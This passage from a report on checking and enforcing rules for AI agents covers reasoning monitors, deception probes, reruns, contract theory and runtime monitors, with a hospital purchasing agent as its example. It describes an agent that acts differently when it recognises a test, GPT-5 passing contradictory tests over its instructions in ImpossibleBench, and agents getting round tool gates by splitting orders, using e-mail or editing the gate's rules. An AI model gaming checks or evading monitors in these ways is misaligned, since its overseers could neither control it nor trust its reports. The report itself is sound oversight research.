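A similar caution applies to the measure of "metagaming" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Metagaming is reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to emphasise that the measure covers only metagaming that the model writes down.

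### Activations, and how far to rely on either

The OpenAI overview concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought. One option is to examine its activations, the numbers its network computes as it produces text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns of activations that accompany deception in known examples, and then run it on new cases. A probe might detect signs of deception that don't appear in what the model writes.

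A probe's output is still only indirect evidence, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Developers have to train the probe on cases where they already know whether the model was deceptive, and the easiest way to produce such cases is to instruct a model to deceive. If deception without instructions produces different patterns, the rates measured on these cases won't apply to it. The probe may also pick up a pattern that accompanies the topic of deception rather than the intention to deceive, and so raise a false alarm when a model writes a detective story.

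The best argument for using written reasoning and activations is that the alternatives are often worse. An overseer who reads only outputs will miss motives altogether and notice many harmful plans only after the agent has carried them out. Incriminating reasoning is also specific. A sentence about a promised favour has few innocent explanations, unlike a price above the market rate, and it gives an investigator a place to start.

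However, the value of written reasoning seems to vary between models, and the results for Astra show that it can fall as models become more capable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the technique valuable but "fragile". Combining it with a probe may add less than it appears to, because both signs come from the same network. A model that considers a forbidden option and rejects it could trigger both, just as a shortage of gloves produced both high prices and few quotes.

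I think this evidence is well worth collecting, because suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate. Clean reasoning offers little reassurance unless somebody has recently measured how often the same model leaves violations out of its reasoning. The hospital should also look for confirmation outside the model. If the agent's reasoning mentions a favour, an auditor can compare the supplier's prices with those that other hospitals paid, and ask the supplier what it promised.

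## Norms that cannot be verified, and the effect of enforcing only the rest

An auditor who suspects that a supplier promised the purchasing agent a favour can compare prices and ask questions. The auditor has no similar way to start checking the hospital's rule against leaving a copy of a bidder's prices outside its systems. If the agent saved a copy on the software company's servers and nobody ever opens it, the order book, the ledger and the suppliers' conduct all look the same as if the copy did not exist.

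A norm is *unverifiable* for a monitor if each record the monitor could obtain is as likely under compliance as under violation. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so checking does not change the odds of a violation. Suppose a norm against keeping copies is unverifiable, and one agent in a hundred breaks it. An auditor who checks an agent will still put the probability that it keeps copies at 1 per cent. Clearing the agent would be correct 99 per cent of the time, with or without the audit.

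The definition has to apply to the whole record, because signs that are uninformative separately may be enough to decide a case together, as with the cameras on the two guards.

A monitor that cannot verify compliance with a norm also cannot create an incentive to comply. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016) describes a model in which an employer cannot see how hard an employee works and must infer it from results. The best contract pays a bonus when the results suggest hard work and imposes a penalty when they suggest the opposite, and both grow with the strength of the evidence. If every result is equally likely whether or not the employee works hard (a likelihood ratio of 1), his pay cannot depend on his effort, so the contract gives him no reason to comply when compliance takes effort.

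According to Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an additional sign is valuable exactly when it adds information about the agent's conduct to what the other signs already reveal, however noisy it is. Suppose that a homeowner's locks affect whether burglars get in but not how much they take. An insurer then learns something about the locks from the break-in and nothing more from the size of the loss.

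Taken strictly, the principle moves many norms out of this grade. If one hidden copy in a thousand comes to light each year, a year without a leak is evidence of compliance, but it multiplies the odds of a violation by only 0.999. An auditor who began with a 20 per cent suspicion would still be at 19.8 per cent after ten years without a leak, so the norm remains unverifiable in practice.

### Absences, private states and single occasions

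The rule about copies requires that no copy exist anywhere. Absence is easy to check in a closed space such as the order book, where a program can read every entry. But a price list takes up only a few kilobytes, and a copy could be on any disk that the agent could reach. Even if a software company shows the auditor a thousand clean disks, it could still have a copy on another one.

Other norms regulate inner states that have no effect on conduct. The shop owner's rule against resenting the customers is an example if a resentful cashier serves them as quickly and politely as everyone else does. Asking him does not help, since he and a contented colleague would give the same answer. For an AI system, a probe of its activations might give evidence of the state, but it is unclear how researchers would find known cases to train the probe on if the state never affects behaviour.

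A norm may also depend on what an agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. Suppose the purchasing agent must be ready to cancel an order whenever a nurse objects, and on Tuesday no nurse objects. Tuesday's record is the same whether the agent would have cancelled the order or ignored an objection. If nurses object on other days, the agent's responses provide some evidence of its general readiness to cancel.

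### Changing the grade

The hospital can test whether the agent was ready to cancel by restoring it to its state on Tuesday, adding an objection from a nurse and running it again. If the agent cancels in 97 of 100 runs, it would probably have cancelled on Tuesday if a nurse had objected. Nobody can do this with a human buyer, who cannot return to Tuesday and would remember the first test during the second.

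This method assumes that the hospital saved the exact version of the agent and everything it had read. It also assumes that the added objection changes nothing else, and that the agent cannot tell a rerun from a real order. An agent that recognised the test could cancel every order in reruns and none in practice.

Reruns are less conclusive about influence. Suppose a norm forbids the agent to take sponsorship into account, and the agent chose a glove maker after reading that the company sponsors the hospital's summer party. The agent chooses this company in 70 of 100 reruns that mention the party and in 50 of 100 that do not. The sponsorship evidently affects the choice, but it may not have decided the original one. Of every 70 choices made with the mention, at least 20 (70 + 50 − 100) and at most 50 would have been the same without it. The mention therefore decided between 20 and 50 of the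 70, so the probability that it decided the original choice lies between 29 and 71 per cent. Further reruns would not narrow this range.

Sealed hardware can make some claims of absence checkable. With *remote attestation*, a chip signs a statement identifying the software running on it. The hospital could encrypt the bidders' prices so that only a chip running an approved program can read them, and approve only a program that compares the prices and then erases them. The software company could not read its copy of the encrypted file, and the hospital would check a signature instead of searching every disk.

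The hospital must then trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key or can read the chip's memory from outside. Someone must also have verified that the approved program erases the prices and has no other way to send them out. Even then, attestation covers only prices that were never readable elsewhere. It cannot rule out that someone copied last year's bids or that a supplier's clerk photographed this year's.

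### Facts that the parties know and a court does not

Economists met the same problem in contracts. A fact is *observable* if the parties to a contract know it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to a court. In this report's terms, the parties and the court are different monitors. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a coal mine that supplies a neighbouring power plant. The mine's manager and the plant's owner may both know what it costs to dig a tonne of coal but be unable to prove it to a court.

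A contract term is of little use if it depends on a fact the court cannot verify. If the contract promised the mine a higher price whenever its costs were high, the manager would always claim high costs, the plant would always deny them, and the court would have to guess. Parties also leave terms out because they cannot describe in advance what they will want. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities, and it may take ten years to learn that the one that matters is ash. This differs from a lack of evidence, because the parties could write a clear contract about ash once they knew it mattered.

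A contract that cannot enforce the desired behaviour directly has to encourage it indirectly. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* lists financial incentives, career concerns and the allocation of control and property as ways to do this. Sanford Grossman and Hart focused on control in a 1986 paper, which Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. They argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide everything about its use that the contract leaves open. For example, if the plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses.

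A manager has less incentive to improve the mine when someone else owns it, because she needs permission to try her ideas and the owner may take the gains. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this trade-off to prisons in 1997. Contracts with private prisons cover food, hygiene, health care and much else, but they specify too little about the use of force and the quality of the guards, so a company can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled ones. A government that runs its own prison can forbid this, though its warden has less reason to look for better methods. They concluded that the case for private management is weak in maximum-security prisons, where violence matters most.

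Another remedy is to base the contract on something a court can check. In Hart and Moore's 1998 model, a manager can pocket a project's revenue, and the investor cannot prove it. The two therefore sign a debt contract, which lets the investor seize the assets if the manager misses a fixed payment. A court can verify a missed payment without knowing the revenue.

This substitute norm can do damage even when nobody has behaved badly. Suppose the manager owes $80 and has honestly earned only $40. The assets would earn $100 next year if she kept them, but would sell for only $60 now. She can't credibly promise the investor a share of the $100, because she could pocket that too. The investor therefore sells the assets for $60, which loses $40 of value.

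### Maskin and Tirole's reply

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that rational parties would not need such remedies. If both know a fact, a well-designed contract can make them reveal it. Hart describes a version for the coal mine in which the manager's pay rises with the cost she reports, so she has a reason to exaggerate. With a true cost of 40 euros a tonne and a false report of 60, it would work as follows:

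1. The manager reports a cost of 60.
2. The plant may accept the report or challenge it by naming another cost, here 40.
3. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party. She then receives an offer to supply coal at 50, halfway between the two figures.
4. If she supplies the coal, her report was false, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays an equal fine to the third party.

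The manager has already paid her fine when she gets the offer. She will accept because she makes 10 euros on every tonne, and accepting shows that she lied. If her cost were 60, she would lose 10 euros a tonne and refuse. The plant therefore gains from challenging a false report and loses from challenging a true one. The manager expects this, so she tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. The court has to determine only what each side said and whether the coal arrived, not what the coal cost.

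Hart accepts the logic of Maskin and Tirole's mechanism. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, the economist Luigi Zingales praised him for having "the intellectual courage to admit defeat" over the foundations of his theory. But eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole proposed the mechanism, Hart knew of no contract that used one like it. Courts might be reluctant to enforce such a contract, but he would have expected some judges to accept it if the mechanism solved the problem.

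Economists have also looked for technical weaknesses. The plant or the manager might collude with the third party, though the contract could prohibit this. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that the mechanism can fail under small departures from common knowledge, such as slight doubts about what the other side knows. If the manager's cost is 60 but the plant wrongly believes it is 40, the plant challenges, she refuses the offer, and both pay a large fine although neither lied.

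Hart's own answer is that people are not fully rational. In his later work with Moore, a party who feels badly treated responds by *shading*, or performing less well in ways that no court can punish. Suppose a buyer values a part at 20, and the part usually costs the seller 10 to make but occasionally costs 16. A contract may fix the price at 10, which rules out a sale when the cost is 16, or let the buyer choose a price between 10 and 16 once both know the cost. Under the second contract, if the buyer pays 10 when the cost is 10, the seller compares this with the 16 he could have received and shades.

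Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this with students in a laboratory. Shading cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot, so a purely self-interested seller would never have done it. Sellers still shaded significantly under the flexible contract, even though buyers offered more than the minimum. They seldom did so at a fixed price set by bidding between two sellers. If sellers had been purely self-interested, buyers should always have preferred the flexible contract, but they often chose the fixed price and earned more from it.

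The experiments support Hart's account of why discretion causes resentment, but they did not test Maskin and Tirole's mechanism. Whether or not it would work between a mine and a power plant, the mechanism needs somebody who knows the fact and has an opposing interest. It could help with a term that is observable but not verifiable. It cannot help with the rule about copies, because nobody at the hospital knows whether a copy exists, so nobody would know when to issue a challenge.

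### How rewards for one task weaken another

An overseer who cannot check every norm may decide to enforce the checkable ones as strictly as possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this can backfire. Their main example was a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and ability to speak and write well, which the tests did not measure.

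The model's key condition is that the tasks are *substitutes* for the agent, so that more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. Write C₁₂ for the amount by which an extra hour on task 1 raises the cost of an additional hour on task 2. The condition is:

`C₁₂ > 0`

Suppose a human buyer at the hospital divides his week between bargaining, which the hospital can measure by the money he saves, and guarding the confidentiality of bids, which it cannot measure at all. Let b and g be the hours he spends on each. His cost in euros, measured from the week he would choose without a bonus, is:

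`C = 5b² + 5g² + 5bg − 60b − 60g + 240`

The term 5bg makes the tasks substitutes. Without a bonus, the buyer spends four hours on each because he takes some pride in his work. With a bonus, he bargains until another hour would cost him as much as it earns him, and guards bids only until another hour would cost him anything. An hour of bargaining saves the hospital 60 euros. The table compares the results for two possible values of an hour of guarding bids. The "total gain" is the value of both tasks minus the buyer's cost. It excludes the bonus, which only moves money from the hospital to the buyer.

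| Bonus per hour of bargaining | Hours bargaining | Hours guarding bids | Buyer's cost | Total gain if guarding is worth €60 an hour | Total gain if it is worth €120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 4 | 4 | €0 | €480 | €720 |
| €30 | 8 | 2 | €60 | €540 | €660 |
| €60 | 12 | 0 | €240 | €480 | €480 |

If bargaining were the buyer's only task, the best bonus would be the full 60 euros. But the buyer also has to keep bids confidential, and a 60-euro bonus makes the buyer stop doing so altogether. Even at the lower value of confidentiality, the hospital and the buyer together do no better with this bonus than with none. At that value, a bonus of 30 euros is better than either. When confidentiality is worth twice as much, any bonus for bargaining does harm.

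These figures follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward. When the hospital can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all, it reduces to:

`best reward for task 1 = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂`

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on each task, and C₂₂ is the amount by which an extra hour on task 2 raises the cost of the next. In the example, C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 5/10, so the best bonus is 60 − 30 = 30 euros, or 60 − 60 = 0 euros when confidentiality is worth more. If confidentiality were worth more still, the best bonus would be negative, which means a penalty for bargaining. If work on one task lowered the cost of work on the other, C₁₂ would be negative and the best bonus would exceed 60 euros.

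The most extreme case is an agent who has a fixed amount of attention to divide between two tasks and does not care how he divides it. Any reward for one task then draws all his effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home improvement contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. Homeowners also need careful work and helpful advice, which are hard to measure. If the job is worthless without them, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even to a builder who does not mind risk.

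They cite patterns in business that fit the model. Franchisees of fast-food chains keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically receive no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it at the chain's expense. This doesn't prove the model, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a job as a manager.

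Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, instead of lowering the reward, an employer can separate the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. The hospital could have one agent bargain and another hold the bids. Adding a second software agent would cost little, but the bargaining agent must then be able to work without seeing the rival prices.

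### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

In the multitask model, the agent neglects the unmeasured task but does real work on the measured one. Holmström describes a worse possibility, in which the agent can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Suppose a unit of real work and a unit of manipulation each raise the score by one point, and x units of either cost the agent x²/2. An agent paid α per point will do α units of each. The employer gains α from the real work, and the two activities together cost α². The net gain, α − α², is greatest when α is ½ and falls to zero when α is 1.

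Holmström's examples involve people under strong pressure to reach a target. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day, and some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. In both cases people appeared to meet the substitute norm, and stricter enforcement gave them more reason to fake the result.

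AI systems can also satisfy a checkable substitute while violating the norm behind it. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The norm was to write the program that the instructions described, and the tests were the checkable substitute. A model could pass the tests only by violating the instructions, so every pass was a proven violation. In one version, built from problems in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time.

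This figure measures whether GPT-5 followed the tests or the instructions when it could not satisfy both. It does not estimate how often the model cheated in ordinary use, where tests and instructions usually agree. The researchers could measure it only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect violations of the real norm. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a truly unverifiable norm, so an overseer who enforces a substitute for one will not learn from the data how far compliance with the substitute differs from compliance with the norm.

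Substitutes also affect agents that don't cheat, such as the drivers who treat 70 mph as the limit once they know what the camera misses. If an overseer publishes the approximated norm, honest agents may conclude that only that norm matters.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this branch of economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), comparing the reward function a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. The designer cannot foresee every situation or specify everything that matters, so the system may maximise its reward and still do something the designer did not want.

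Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. Its designer did not think of a vase in the robot's path, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase. They attribute the difference to the law, customs and shared expectations that surround a human contract and supply its missing terms. They therefore propose research on AI systems that can learn to fill gaps in the same way, as well as on better reward functions.

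Not all of the economic results carry over to AI systems. An employee has his own interests and finds effort burdensome, while an AI system acquires its tendencies largely from training. The closest equivalent of C₁₂ is probably a conflict in training, where changes that raise the score on a measured task make the system worse at an unmeasured one. A developer facing such a conflict may do better to train less intensively on the measured task, but the economic model gives no reason to hold back if the same abilities serve both tasks. Developers would have to test each pair of tasks to find out which is the case.

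Implied terms also help only if the agent wants to follow them. A system may know that people dislike broken vases and still break one by taking the shortest path, if its reward depends only on the boxes.

### Should anyone issue a norm that nobody can check?

One view is that an unverifiable norm does not belong in a rulebook. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose that every norm's description include a means of detecting violations, a sanction, and a plan for repairing the damage. For the rule about copies, the hospital would have no means of detection to list, so the sanction and the repair plan would never take effect.

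Such a norm can also put honest agents at a disadvantage. Suppose two software companies compete for the hospital's contract, and making sure that no copies remain costs 10,000 euros a year. The company that follows the rule has to charge for this work. The other can make the same promise, ignore the rule, and win the contract with a lower price if the hospital chooses on price. Somebody may also enforce the rule by guesswork and punish agents for looking suspicious.

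The opposing view is that norms also guide agents who wish to comply. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own argument for fixed pay depends on this. Their builder enjoys his work up to a point. Without a bonus, he is indifferent about how he divides his time, so he is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks, even though she cannot check whether he does. The fixed wage works because she states an unverifiable norm and he has no reason to disregard it.

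The laboratory experiments offer modest support. When Hart and his colleagues let buyers explain in advance how they planned to set the price, flexible contracts worked better, though the trade-off between flexible and fixed contracts remained. The subjects were students playing for small stakes, so the effect may be weaker in a large company under pressure to cut costs.

A stated norm may also become enforceable later, for example if an employee of the software company reports a hidden copy next year or the hospital installs attested hardware. It will then matter that the agent already had a duty not to keep a copy. Without the rule, the company could reply that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

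The second view seems right when the agent gives up little by complying, or when it has no rival that gains by ignoring the norm. The hospital loses little by telling its agent not to keep copies, as long as it doesn't reward or penalize the agent based on a guess about whether it complied, and doesn't assure bidders that no copies exist. The first view is stronger when the agent gives up a lot by complying and competitors can ignore the norm unnoticed. In that case, the hospital would do better to keep the prices away from the agent than to rely on the rule.

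## Detecting a violation and preventing one

Keeping the bidders' prices from the purchasing agent prevents it from copying them, although nobody could have checked whether it had. Violations that can be detected but not prevented are also common. For example, a program can check whether the agent paid for its gloves before the books closed, but it cannot make the agent pay.

According to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, designers can enforce a norm by constraining the agent so that it cannot break the norm, or by detecting violations and reacting to them. They add that prevention requires full control over whoever the norm addresses. This seems slightly too strong, since control over the forbidden act is enough. For example, a bank can stop a payment without controlling anything else its customer does.

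### Gatekeepers

Electronic institutions prevent many violations by design. On AMELI, a platform for running them, outside agents never exchange messages directly. Each agent has a *governor*, a program that passes on only the messages the institution permits at that moment. For every kind of meeting, such as an auction round, the designer draws a graph whose arrows are the only permitted messages. If a buyer bids after the round has closed, the governor discards the bid, so no sanction is necessary.

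The governor also keeps a list of its agent's unfulfilled obligations, such as paying for the goods it has won. It can recognise a payment message and cross the obligation off, but it cannot make the agent pay by filtering messages. Governors also cannot control anything that isn't a message inside the institution. If two buyers agree by telephone to keep their bids low, their governors will forward the low bids.

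### The organ that stops halfway

For violations that it cannot rule out, an institution needs the means of detection, the sanction and the repair plan that Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues want in every norm's description. Their example forbids the person or program that allocates organs to assign one without first ensuring that it is compatible with the recipient:

| Part of the norm's description | Content |
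|---|---|
| Violation | The allocator has assigned the organ without ensuring compatibility |
| Detection | An alarm goes off when an assignment starts, and the system checks whether the allocator has ensured compatibility |
| Sanction | Inform the board |
| Repair | Stop the assignment, record the incident, wait for the compatibility check, verify that it took place, and resume |

Suppose the allocator starts to assign a kidney without completing the check. The system stops the assignment and informs the board. If the allocator then completes the check, the assignment resumes.

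This plan is closer to prevention than its labels suggest. A violation requires a finished assignment, but the alarm goes off at the start. The "repair" therefore stops the assignment before the violation is complete, and the message to the board reports a violation that is not yet complete. An alarm at the end would match the definition better, but the repair would be much harder because surgeons might already have implanted the kidney.

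### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can prevent if its only power is to terminate a program that is about to break a norm. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far and which step comes next. Firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems are of this type. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety norms, whose violations always show in a finite record. His argument has three steps:

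1. The monitor observes a single run of the program, so the norm must judge each run separately.
2. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let it break the norm in the hope that a later step will put things right.
3. The monitor has to intervene after a finite time, so every violation must show by then.

One of his examples is a prohibition on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor allows everything until the program reads a file, then terminates the program the first time it tries to send a message. An obligation to serve every customer who has paid is harder to enforce. The monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after a payment, but the seller can still do nothing, and halting it would not serve the customer.

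There are even some safety norms that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the program. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation is easy to prove, but terminating the program cannot prevent one, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps, though the user still doesn't get the resource.

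A monitor can also enforce a norm by enforcing a stricter one. A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce exactly the rule that confidential information must not leak, because whether information leaked depends on what the program would have done if the information had been different. A ban on sending messages after reading a confidential file would prevent leaks by message, but it would also block messages unrelated to the file. The strictest option is to never let the program start, which would prevent all leaks.

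### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action on the program's behalf. These powers allow them to enforce some norms that are not safety norms.

Suppose the hospital requires a written justification for every order, without a deadline. When the agent places an order it has not yet justified, a halting monitor can't determine whether a justification will follow. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions holds the order until the agent writes its justification, then sends the order and files the justification with it. If the agent never writes one, the monitor never sends the order. Every order that leaves the hospital therefore complies, and the only effect on an honest agent is that its orders may be delayed.

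*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) gives two requirements for such monitors. A *sound* monitor always enforces the norm. A *transparent* monitor leaves a compliant program's behaviour unchanged or replaces it with equivalent behaviour. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a good enforcer of any prohibition. A delayed order is not always equivalent to a prompt one, since the ward might run out of gloves while the order waits.

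Cassar also notes that a designer who writes an edit automaton by hand has to specify both what the norm requires and where the monitor should suppress or insert actions. His method generates the monitor from a logical formula, but so far it works only for safety norms that a monitor can enforce by suppressing actions alone.

A monitor can insert an action only if it has the power to perform it. A monitor with access to the hospital's bank account can pay an overdue invoice, but no program can examine a patient when a doctor fails to. Monitors that insert actions are also harder to combine. Schneider showed that several halting monitors can run side by side and enforce all their norms, but a monitor that pays overdue invoices might exceed a spending limit that another monitor enforces.

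### Events that nobody can block

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's result by separating the events a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In its main example, the monitor can block logins, requests and deliveries, but can only observe failures and the ticks that a clock sends after every unit of time.

The prohibition in the example rules out logins for at least three time units after a failure. When the monitor observes a failure, it counts ticks and blocks every login until enough have passed. Because a violation of this norm always ends with a login, the monitor can prevent every violation.

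The obligation requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After a request and three ticks, the system can still comply by delivering immediately. If a fourth tick comes before the delivery, the system has broken the norm, and the monitor could not have blocked the tick. Shutting the system down after the third tick would also cut off deliveries that would have arrived on time.

Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a norm exactly when it meets three conditions:

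- A system that has not done anything yet complies.
- A program can determine whether a given record could still be the beginning of a compliant behaviour.
- Every violating behaviour has a beginning that ends with a blockable event and that no continuation can make compliant.

The obligation to deliver fails the third condition. The request is blockable, but a delivery can still follow it, and the event that rules out compliance is a tick.

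Here is what each power achieves for the two norms:

| Power of the monitor | No login soon after a failure | Deliver within three time units |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the program | Prevents violations, but ends the program | Detects violations |
| Suppress actions | Prevents violations, and the program continues | Detects violations, or avoids them by refusing all requests |
| Insert actions | Adds nothing useful | Prevents violations if the monitor can make the delivery itself |

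Refusing all requests is sound but not transparent, since it also stops every request that the system would have met on time.

A norm may also forbid something that nobody controls. In another of their examples, a program that fails must undo its steps in reverse order before it continues. Suppose it takes two steps, fails, undoes the second step and then fails again. The second failure breaks the norm because the first step has not yet been undone. A monitor could enforce this norm only if it could block failures. Otherwise, the designer should rewrite the norm to specify what the program must do after a second failure.

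A program can sometimes find such problems before the monitor is in use. If a finite automaton describes the norm, testing whether the norm is enforceable is PSPACE-complete, as is testing a combination of monitors. The test is harder (EXPSPACE-complete) for norms with time limits written in temporal logic. For norms that need an unlimited stack of remembered steps, as the undo rule does, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

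### Acting before the last compliant option disappears

If a monitor intervenes only at the forbidden step, the agent may have no permitted step left. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) therefore use a *guard*, a function that determines which next states are allowed after each history. A good guard excludes all runs that break the norm and no others, and it always leaves at least one next step.

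The hospital's agent could face a choice between two contracts, which has the same structure as one of their examples. Under the first, the supplier builds a custom bed, and the agent then has to order it for 8,000 euros, which exceeds the limit. Under the second, the agent places small orders indefinitely. Neither signing the first contract nor building the bed breaks the limit.

A guard that looks three steps ahead detects the 8,000-euro order and blocks the first contract. A guard that looks only two steps ahead allows the agent to sign that contract. At the next step, the guard detects that the only path leads to a violation and blocks that path, so the agent is stuck.

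For a norm that forbids certain states, a guard never needs to look more steps ahead than the model has states. A path of that length must visit some state twice, so an agent that can avoid the forbidden states for that long can avoid them forever by repeating the loop between the two visits. Alechina and colleagues also describe a method that takes less computation. It finds in advance every state from which a violation is unavoidable. At run time, the guard looks one step ahead and blocks any move into one of those states, such as "first contract signed".

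A guard cannot perfectly enforce every obligation that has no deadline. If an agent must file a purchasing plan at some point, a guard that always lets it wait may allow it never to file, while forcing it to file today rules out filing tomorrow, which would also comply. To ensure compliance, the guard has to end the wait at some point, which in effect adds a deadline to the norm.

These guarantees hold only if the model includes everything that can happen next. If a supplier could also impose an 8,000-euro order under the second contract, but the model omitted this, the guard would steer the agent into the same problem.

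### Enforcing data-protection duties

*Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) applies suppression and insertion to the European Union's data protection law. Its monitor can suppress a web application's use of personal data. It can also cause the application to erase or correct data, give users access to it, or notify other companies of an erasure. It can observe users' actions, such as giving consent or requesting an erasure, but cannot suppress or cause them.

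They write the rulebook as a list of possible violations, including these two (in simplified form):

`The application uses data AND it has neither the user's current consent nor another legal ground`

`The user has requested erasure AND the application has not erased the data in time`

The monitor prevents a violation by making one part of the violation's description false. It suppresses the use in the first case and causes the erasure in the second. A rulebook of this form is enforceable because every violation on the list includes either an event the monitor can suppress or the absence of an event the monitor can cause. The duty to erase has a deadline, like the duty to deliver, which a halting monitor could not enforce. This monitor can enforce the duty to erase by ordering the deletion itself.

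The system works in four steps:

1. When a user enters data, a browser extension sends the user's consent choices to a separate privacy platform and gives each piece of data a unique tag.
2. The application runs in an environment that carries the tags through every calculation. An average of ten people's ages therefore has ten tags.
3. Before the application outputs anything, it must state a purpose. The environment asks the platform whether the people behind the tags have consented to that purpose, and suppresses the output if the answer is no.
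4. If a user requests an erasure through the platform's dashboard, the platform instructs the environment to find and delete everything with the relevant tag, and to notify other companies that received the data.

Hublet and colleagues tested the system on a microblogging site, a conference manager and a health record manager. Ordinary requests took up to about ten times as long as in the same applications without privacy enforcement, but still less than 75 milliseconds. Waiting for the platform's verdicts took up 70 to 90 per cent of that time. These delays are acceptable for a website, though the researchers leave very large databases to future work. Privacy-specific code made up less than 10 per cent of each application.

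The monitor cannot judge whether an application's claim to a legal ground is valid. It records the claim, and the user can object later. A dishonest company could therefore claim a ground for everything and continue until somebody objected. Notifying another company of an erasure does not delete that company's copy.

The law allows at most one month for an erasure. Hublet and colleagues offer versions of the rule that wait up to 30 days, but a request received on 10 February is due by 10 March, so a monitor that waited the full 30 days would enforce the erasure too late. Hublet and colleagues suggest that erasing the data immediately may be closest to the spirit of the law.

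### An AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts mainly through *tool calls*, in which the model writes a function's name and input values, and ordinary software runs the function. The operator can put a gate between the model and that software to check each call against written rules, much as a governor filters messages. The hospital's gate would refuse a call to order a bed for 6,000 euros and return the reason, so that the agent could look for a cheaper bed.

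The agent might respond by ordering the frame and the mattress separately for 3,000 euros each. If the hospital meant to limit the total, it needs a rule that adds up related orders. A gate can't enforce the duty to pay before the books close, because the agent violates that duty by not making a call, which leaves the gate nothing to block. The hospital could instead use ordinary software to make any outstanding payment on the last day.

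Two of Schneider's warnings about monitors apply to such gates. A ban on sending messages covers only the ways of sending that the designer has identified, and some of these ways may be buried deep in the system. If the purchasing agent has an e-mail account, it can order a bed by writing to the supplier, which bypasses the gate on the ordering tool. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor, so if it can edit files, it should have no access to those that contain the gate's rules.

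The ban on sending after reading would help when the agent reads one bidder's prices and then writes to another, but it would end the agent's negotiations for the rest of the session. Hublet and colleagues' tags allow finer control in an ordinary application, where the environment can follow each piece of data. Data is harder to follow through a language model, since anything the model has read may influence any word it writes. A cautious system would have to tag everything the model produced after reading the prices, which would be almost as restrictive as the ban.

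An operator should therefore measure how much legitimate work a gate prevents, as well as how many violations. Suppose that without a gate, an agent completes 900 of 1,000 test tasks, 40 of them by breaking a rule. With the gate, it completes 850, all lawfully. The gate has removed 40 violations, but lawful completions have fallen from 860 to 850. At least ten tasks that the agent used to complete lawfully now fail, and more if it found lawful ways to complete some of the 40 tasks for which it had broken a rule.

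### Sanctions need somebody to apply them

*Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) uses game theory to compare blocking with sanctions. Blocking removes the forbidden move from the game. An automatic penalty leaves the move available but makes it a bad choice. If a person or another agent has to apply the penalty, the game gets a second player, who also has to follow a rule that requires punishing violations and rewarding compliance.

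In their example, the two players receive these payoffs:

| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates the norm | Agent 1, enforcer 0 | Agent 0, enforcer 1 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, enforcer 0 | Agent 1, enforcer 1 |

The enforcer gains by doing its duty, whatever the agent does. The agent can expect this, so it complies. But if the enforcer did equally well by neglecting its duty, it would have no reason to act, and an agent that expected this neglect would do better by violating the norm.

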